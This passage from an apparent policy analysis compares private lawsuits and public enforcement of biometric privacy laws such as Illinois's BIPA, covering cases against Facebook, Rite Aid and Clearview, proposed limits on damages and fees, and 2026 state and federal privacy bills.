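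But Rite Aid had already switched the system off in 2020, after a Reuters investigation and more than three years before the order. The order included no fine, and the company was already in bankruptcy. It closed its last shops in 2025. The order probably matters more as a warning to other retailers that they must test such systems for errors and train staff to use them. The FTC did not sue the vendors that supplied the technology, and losing one customer for five years is a modest penalty for a vendor.

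### Europe's fines on Clearview

European regulators have imposed much larger penalties on Clearview than American plaintiffs have collected. They can fine a company that processes Europeans' data even if it has no office in Europe.

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Britain | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €25.2 million |
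| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

*Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* also lists Austria among the countries that fined Clearview, but the Austrian regulator found the company's conduct unlawful without imposing a fine.

Regulators in the four EU countries fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million, and there is no public record that it has paid any of it. France's figure includes €5.2 million that its regulator added because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying the original decision. Clearview challenged the British fine, and a tribunal overturned it in 2023. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the regulator did have authority over the company and sent the case back.

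Clearview has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there, so regulators have little to seize and no sales to stop. The share of the maximum that the company actually pays (r in the formula for expected liability) is close to zero. The fines may still deter Clearview from entering the European market, and would probably deter a similar company that already had assets there. The Dutch regulator said it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable, and noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in 2025.

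### Private and public enforcement compared

| | BIPA suits | Texas attorney general | FTC and Rite Aid | European fines on Clearview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Facebook settled about five years after the first suit | Meta settled in 29 months, but the law was 12 years old when Texas sued | Order came over three years after use ended | First fine came about two years after the exposé |
| Companies reached | Thousands of suits, many against local employers | Two very large companies | One large retailer | One foreign start-up |
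| Money | At least $1 billion | $2.775 billion | None | No recorded payment |
| Change required | Consent or deletion in some settlements | Little change to existing products | Five-year ban and deletion | Orders to stop and delete, which Clearview has resisted |

Private plaintiffs reach far more companies. Chamber of Progress' *Who Benefits from BIPA?*, a technology trade group's analysis from about 2023, found that 88 percent of BIPA suits were disputes between workers and employers over time clocks, and that 40 percent were against companies based in Illinois. Fensom and colleagues found a much lower share of workers' cases, 58 percent, probably because their study left out state courts. If deterrence depends on the chance of a suit, private enforcement is clearly the stronger deterrent for these employers.

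Public officials seem to do at least as well as private plaintiffs against the largest companies once they decide to act. They do not have to organize a class or share the money with class lawyers, and Texas obtained more from two cases than the best-known BIPA settlements produced combined. But a company cannot easily tell whether officials will act. A Texas company that ignored the law in 2010 was safe for more than a decade, compared with about five years in Illinois before the first suits.

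Michael Karanicolas, a legal scholar quoted in TechSpot's *A growing number of states are restricting corporate use of facial recognition*, thinks that large class settlements can be "genuinely effective at shaping companies' attitudes". The restrictions in Illinois support this view for companies with valuable businesses in the state. But the same article cites PimEyes, a foreign service that lets anyone search for a face online and that American law has trouble reaching. Europe has had the same trouble reaching Clearview. The ACLU's lawsuit could close Clearview's private market because Clearview is an American company, and an American court could punish it for disobeying the order.

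## Objections to private lawsuits and ways of drafting the law

Opponents of private lawsuits seldom deny that the suits change what companies sell. They argue that the suits fall on the wrong companies, cost too much and mostly benefit lawyers. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, made this case in two papers. *Ill-Suited* (Brennan, 2019) criticises private privacy suits in general, while *Mapping a Privacy Path* (Brown and Scott, 2019) advises state legislators to forbid or at least limit them. ITIF (2025) asked Congress to leave a private right of action out of any federal privacy law.

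On the other side, the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Stacy Rosenbach's lawsuit before the Illinois Supreme Court. Scholz, Citron and Solove also defend private suits, though Solove concedes on his blog that class actions often fail to deter.

Legislators have options between a law like BIPA and no right to sue. IAPP's *Private right of action shouldn't be a yes/no proposition* points out that the rules on damages and legal fees can expand or curtail private enforcement. Each rule changes a term in the formula for expected liability, p(N·d·r + L + B), often by different amounts for an employer with a time clock and a company with a secret face database.

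### Suits without harm

Brennan contrasts privacy claims with older kinds of lawsuit. If a neighbour tramples your crops, the loss and the culprit are obvious, but privacy harms are mostly intangible and hard to trace. An identity theft victim whose data was stolen from a grocery shop, a bank and a doctor in the same year cannot tell which leak the thief used. The objection is most persuasive when a worker knew how an employer's time clock worked, would have signed a release if asked, and lost nothing.

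Tracing is rarely a problem for a worker suing over a time clock. One of Brennan's examples also supports the other side. Web users alleged that PulsePoint, an advertising company, had circumvented their browsers' privacy settings to track them, and the courts dismissed the case because the users could not show an injury. If the allegation was true, PulsePoint overrode the users' deliberate choice, and they could not make it pay damages. On Citron and Solove's view, such conduct can call for deterrence even if there is no loss to compensate.

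A legislature that accepts the objection can require plaintiffs to prove injury. This requirement lowers both p and N, and it protects secret products most, because people in a face database can rarely prove what happened to their data.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers biometric data despite its name, and companies generally need consent to collect more than a requested service requires. But people sue through the state's consumer protection law, which requires an injury to "business or property" and sets no fixed sum per violation. A judge may triple a proven loss, but the increase cannot exceed $25,000. Someone whose face template is stored in a database but not used would probably have no claim. The Act also excludes employees' data and contractors processing data for government agencies, so it would not apply to the typical BIPA defendant or to a vendor running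 searches for the police. The first class action under it, filed against Amazon in February 2025, concerned location data from phone apps.

### Pressure to settle

Brown and Scott argue that companies settle even when they have done nothing wrong, to avoid legal costs, bad press and the risk of enormous damages. The risk of damages alone can make settling worthwhile. Suppose a company has a 90 percent chance of winning a suit that would cost it $500 million to lose. Its expected loss is $50 million, so it should prefer to settle for $30 million, even though it is probably innocent.

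It is unclear how often the threat of ruinous damages makes companies settle weak claims under BIPA. Large classes have settled for a small fraction of the statutory maximum, which could mean that the threat has little effect or that the claims were weak and the companies paid anyway. Some of the pressure to settle is also simply deterrence. Six Flags did not dispute on appeal that it had broken the law, and a company in that position has no obvious right to be spared that pressure.

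Brown and Scott recommend capping damages. In class actions, the federal law on abusive debt collection limits the class to $500,000 or 1 percent of the defendant's net worth, whichever is less. A cap prevents ruinous awards, but once a company reaches it, each additional person adds nothing to the damages. At $1,000 a person, a company with a $500,000 cap would owe the same amount for five million faces as for 500. That is a poor rule for surveillance products, which can add people to a database at almost no cost.

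Legislators could instead allow suits only for injunctions, which removes N·d·r from the formula and leaves the cost of defence (L) and the lost business (B). The ACLU's suit against Clearview could still have gone ahead, but an employer could wait until it was sued and then hand out consent forms. There would also be no fund to pay the lawyers, so p would depend on whether the loser must pay the winner's fees and on how many cases groups such as the ACLU could afford.

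### Gains to lawyers

The figures critics quote most often come from the Chamber of Progress study, which its economist Kaitlyn Harger wrote in April 2023. Early backers of this technology trade group included Amazon, Facebook and Google, all of which have faced BIPA lawsuits. In November 2022 Harger searched Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and found 296 federal and 381 state cases. She read them and classified 88 percent as disputes over time clocks. After removing those, and duplicates from cases that had moved between courts, she had 121 consumer cases. She found enough detail to analyse eight class settlements, together worth just over $900 million.

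In those eight settlements, law firms received an average of $11.5 million each per case. People who filed claims received an average of $506 each, with individual payments ranging from $106 to $2,281. Harger concluded that the plaintiffs' lawyers benefited most from the consumer cases.

The average of $11.5 million per law firm is not comparable to the average of $506 per claimant, because one firm may represent millions of people. Facebook's settlement made up more than 70 percent of the $900 million total. In that case, the claimants' three law firms shared $97.5 million, or 15 percent of the fund, while the claimants received roughly $550 million. Across the settlements, the average cap on lawyers' fees was 30 percent. It is reasonable to object that 30 percent is too much, but that is a much milder complaint than the one the two averages suggest.

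The $506 figure also gives every settlement equal weight, whatever the number of claimants. Most of the claimants were in the Facebook case and received about $397. Harger had no record of how many people filed claims in one settlement, so she assumed 9 percent did. The average leaves out workers, who by her count brought most of the suits, and class members who never filed a claim.

The case counts also have problems. If 121 of the 677 cases, or 18 percent, involved consumers, time clocks cannot have accounted for 88 percent unless Harger took that share from a longer list. Her database shows 134 suits in 2019, up from nine in 2018, which she describes as a 1,400 percent increase. Brown, Pozza and colleagues, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in 2021, counted nearly 300 suits in 2019, almost four times the 2018 figure. Harger's search evidently missed many cases, particularly early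 ones. She also found that 57 percent of the consumer cases were dismissed, but acknowledged that some of these may have been settled privately.

Other groups have since overstated the result. According to Biometric Update's *Limit to accrual of biometric data privacy violation penalties*, the Illinois Chamber of Commerce put average legal fees at $11.5 million per lawsuit. That would come to $7.8 billion for all 677 cases, more than eight times what the eight companies paid in total.

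The underlying complaint still holds after these corrections. Four firms earned more than $30 million each from the consumer settlements alone. Brennan reports that in class actions over unwanted calls and texts, only 4 to 8 percent of eligible people usually file a claim, while lawyers commonly take 25 to 30 percent of the fund.

Brown and Scott want states that allow private suits to limit lawyers' fees. A low percentage cap would end small cases first, since a tenth of a large settlement is still a lot of money. Legislators could instead base the fee on the money that class members actually collect. Lawyers would then have a reason to find their clients and pay them automatically, and the company would still pay as much.

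### Small employers

A restaurant owner with 40 staff might buy a fingerprint time clock from a vendor that never mentions BIPA. The owner could owe $40,000 for collecting the prints, perhaps another $40,000 for sending them to a payroll company, and more than either amount in legal fees. Brown and colleagues cite the Illinois Chamber of Commerce's view that most businesses sued under BIPA are small, and stress that the Act gives businesses no chance to correct a mistake before they are sued.

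Large damages are a wasteful way to inform a restaurant owner about a consent form. The usual reply is that the form costs almost nothing, but that is true only for someone who knows about it. The objection seems the fairest of those made against private lawsuits, and also the easiest to meet.

A cure period would be the main protection for companies against private lawsuits. The plaintiff must describe the violation in writing, and cannot sue if the company fixes it in time. California's consumer privacy law gives companies 30 days before some suits over data breaches. Brown and Scott would also protect a company that is making a good-faith effort to fix the violation but has not finished by the deadline.

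A letter achieves as much as a lawsuit with an owner who would have complied anyway, but a cure period removes a less scrupulous owner's reason to comply before the letter arrives. The owner would owe nothing for five years of unlawful scanning if everyone signed a release in the following month. Legislators could reduce this problem by allowing each company to cure only once, and only for negligent violations, and by requiring it to delete any data for which it cannot obtain consent. A cure period does little about hidden products, because somebody has to discover the violation before writing a letter.

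Exempting companies below a certain size would also protect the restaurant. But a threshold based on the number of employees would exempt a face search start-up with 30 staff and a billion photographs. The number of people in a company's database is a better measure.

### Useful products

Brown and Scott argue that the fear of a lawsuit that could close the company makes businesses hesitate over new products, even when the suit would fail. The best evidence for this is that companies withhold some doorbell and photo features from Illinois. A homeowner with poor eyesight might well want a doorbell that announces a friend by name.

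However, that homeowner cannot consent for the friend or the postman. If nearly all visitors would agree to the scan, the law keeps a useful product off the market because asking them is awkward, but if many would refuse, the product's withdrawal is what the legislature intended. Nobody seems to have surveyed enough visitors to establish how many would agree.

The objection is stronger for products that analyse a face without identifying the person, such as a camera that warns a tired driver. SB2051, a bill before the Illinois General Assembly, would exempt vehicle safety systems that do not identify anyone or keep biometric data longer than necessary. Because the exemption is so narrow, it would reduce privacy protection very little.

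A broader approach would keep all of BIPA's duties but let individuals sue only over the worst violations. The Chamber of Progress study describes a 2022 law review article by Emma Graham that proposed allowing suits only over unlawful disclosure. That would protect employers who scan their staff openly from lawsuits, but it would also protect a company that secretly built a face database for its own use. A face search company might also argue that it discloses only photographs and links, not the templates.

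A right to sue limited to sale and covert collection would cover both companies but not the employer. Attorneys general could enforce the remaining duties, such as publishing a deletion policy. "Covert" is difficult to define, however. If a sign at the door is enough to make collection no longer covert, a shop can scan every customer without asking permission.

### Inconsistent rulings

Brown and Scott also argue that privacy laws are technical and often vague, so expert officials should decide how to apply them. BIPA's history partly supports this. Courts did not settle until 2023 how long people had to sue and whether every scan counted as a separate violation, and judges still disagree about when a time-clock vendor "collects" a fingerprint. A regulator with the power to make rules could have answered all three questions in 2009.

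Regulators' answers do not always last, however. The Federal Communications Commission tried to clarify the law on automated calls in 2015. According to Brennan, plaintiffs filed 2,127 suits in the 17 months before the order and 3,121 in the 17 months after it, and a federal appeals court later struck down important parts of the order. An official who never brings a case also gives companies no guidance, as happened in Texas for thirteen years.

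Differences between state privacy laws are a separate problem. ITIF's *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) estimated that fifty state laws could impose more than $1 trillion in out-of-state costs over ten years, at least $200 billion of it on small businesses. This was a projection, since most of those laws did not exist. It is also an argument for a single federal law, which could include a right to sue.

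One remedy that keeps private suits is a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it follows specified procedures. For example, an attorney general could publish a model consent screen for time clocks, and any employer who used it would be protected. This strengthens the incentive to comply because it lowers p almost to zero for companies that comply and leaves it unchanged for the rest. However, industry groups could persuade officials to approve procedures that don't protect anyone's privacy.

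### Two companies under different rules

The next table applies these choices to two invented companies, each facing claims of $1,000 a person.

- The employer has scanned 500 workers without releases. It puts the chance of a suit at 20 percent, and would expect to settle for 90 percent of the maximum and spend $200,000 on its defence. It could easily comply with an injunction.
- The face search company has templates of a million residents and a staff of 30. It puts the chance of a suit at 30 percent, and would expect to settle for 5 percent of the maximum and spend $3 million on its defence. It expects to lose $20 million of business to an injunction, after allowing for the chance that the court refuses one.

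The chance of a suit stays the same unless the table says otherwise.

| Rule | Term it changes | Employer's expected liability | Face search company's expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special limits | None | $130,000 | $21.9 million |
| Proof of injury, assuming it prevents nine suits in ten | p | $13,000 | $2.19 million |
| Notice and time to cure | p | $0 if it cures | $21.9 million if it cannot cure |
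| Class damages capped at $500,000 | N·d·r | $130,000 | $7.05 million |
| Injunctions only | N·d·r | $40,000 | $6.9 million |
| Exemption for companies with under 1,000 staff | p | $0 | $0 |
| Lawyers' fees capped at 10 percent | p | Lower, since the fee would be only $45,000 | Almost unchanged, since the fee would be $2.5 million even if the settlement halved |
| Suits only over sale and covert collection | p | $0 | $21.9 million |

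The cap does not help the employer, although business groups often cite small employers when they ask for one. The cure period and the limited right help the employer but not the face search company. However, both leave the employer with little financial reason to collect releases unprompted, so they work best in a state whose attorney general sometimes checks compliance.

### State bills in 2026

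New York came closest to adopting a law like BIPA. The New York State Senate's *Biometric Privacy Act* (2025), introduced by Senator John Liu, originally left enforcement to the attorney general. An amendment in May 2026 added a private right of action, and the senate passed the bill 41 to 20 on June 3. LegiScan's tracking page, *NY S01422* (2025), records that the bill went to the Assembly the same day and lists it as dead. An earlier version passed the senate 43 to 18 in 2024 but also died, according to Privacy Daily's *NY Biometric Privacy Bills Advance; Age-Verification Legislation Fails* (2025).

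The amended bill, the New York State Senate's *Biometric Identifier Privacy Act* (2025), S1422A, would have been tougher than BIPA in several ways:

- **Damages and fees.** It used BIPA's $1,000 and $5,000 but required courts to award legal fees to winning plaintiffs. The attorney general could separately seek up to $20,000 per violation.
- **Photographs and strangers.** It covered data taken from a photograph and used to recognise "a known or unknown individual". That would have settled two disputes about BIPA in the plaintiffs' favour.
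- **Employers.** A worker's release counted only if the employer had first documented why biometric collection was strictly necessary. The reply that employers need only a form would no longer have been true.
- **Repeat scans.** Negligently scanning the same person again for the same use was not a new violation. The bill gave no such protection for reckless scans, so a plaintiff could have argued for $5,000 each time. At two scans a day for 250 days, that is $2.5 million a year for one worker.

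The bill had no cure period, cap or size threshold, but it kept BIPA's exemptions for financial institutions and for contractors working for state or local government. A vendor could therefore still have run face searches for the New York police. The Business Council of New York State's *A.1362A (Gunther)/S.4457A (Liu)* had opposed an earlier biometric bill as a potentially huge financial burden on business.

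Illinois legislators have proposed narrowing BIPA further since the 2024 amendment. *HB2838* (2025) would cut the time limit for suing from five years to one, give companies 30 days to fix violations, and exempt time clocks that store a mathematical representation of a fingerprint. It would also let companies scan people without a release for a "security purpose", which includes preventing theft and controlling access to property. The House sent it back to its Rules Committee in March 2026. *SB3122* (2026) is similar, and *SB3856* (2026) contains only the security provision. Biometric Update reports that some labour unions also favour further changes to BIPA, hoping for more jobs.

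The time-clock and cure provisions address the complaint about small employers, but the security provision would let an Illinois shop scan every customer's face to look for known thieves. HB3667, another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, goes further. It would exclude mathematical representations that cannot recreate the original face or fingerprint, a category that includes most templates. It would also exclude anyone with whom the company has no knowing contact, and extend the contractor exemption to federal agencies. Together, these changes would end almost every BIPA claim against a company like Clearview.

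The West Virginia Legislature's *House Bill 5567* (2026) proposed a biometric privacy act with a right to sue, as did a bill in the Missouri House of Representatives. Massachusetts legislators are considering a general privacy law, and Suresh (2026) argued in October, in *To maximize consumer protection*, that the law must let people sue.

### Federal bills

According to a research project published by the FTC, Congress's privacy talks had stalled over whether individuals could sue and whether federal law would preempt, or override, state law. Two bills tried to trade a right to sue for preemption. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have overridden most state privacy laws, but not BIPA, and created a limited federal right to sue. A House committee approved it 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Biometric Update's *Is digital privacy about to become a basic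 right* reported that the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 also included a right to sue, over the ITIF's objections. That bill failed too.

In April 2026, House Republicans abandoned the compromise of pairing preemption with a right to sue. Their SECURE Data Act would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions, but it gives individuals no right to sue. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it, and they would have to give companies 45 days to fix a violation before acting. According to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers push national data privacy rules amid state preemption concerns*, IAPP expected the override to displace general state privacy laws and possibly some laws on particular kinds of data. BIPA covers one particular kind of data, so courts would probably have to decide whether it survived.

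The bill's supporters say that businesses need one set of rules instead of the laws of 22 states. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that at a hearing on June 3, Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC criticised the bill's lack of a private right of action. Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reports that Hawaii's consumer protection office objected that the federal law would prevent the state from setting stricter rules in response to new technologies. If the bill displaced BIPA, enforcement would depend entirely on public officials, and a company they contacted could avoid penalties by complying within 45 days.

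Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, proposed nearly the opposite in March. Her *Online Privacy Act of 2026*, H.R. 8014 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would create a federal Digital Privacy Agency and let anyone aggrieved by a violation sue for an injunction. People could also sue for damages, and a non-profit privacy group could represent a class, but ordinary class actions for damages would not be allowed. If the group won, it would recover its reasonable expenses, including lawyers' fees, and the class members would divide the damages equally.

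This design addresses the complaint about lawyers, because nobody would take a percentage of the fund. It also suits hidden products, because people would have three years from discovering a violation to sue, and the bill's exception for publicly available information does not cover biometric data collected without a person's knowledge. But the section on private suits sets no fixed sum per violation, so people without a provable loss might recover little. The main threat to a company would be an injunction, and the number of suits would depend on how many cases non-profit groups could afford to lose.

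Both bills were referred to committees, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them before its current term ends.
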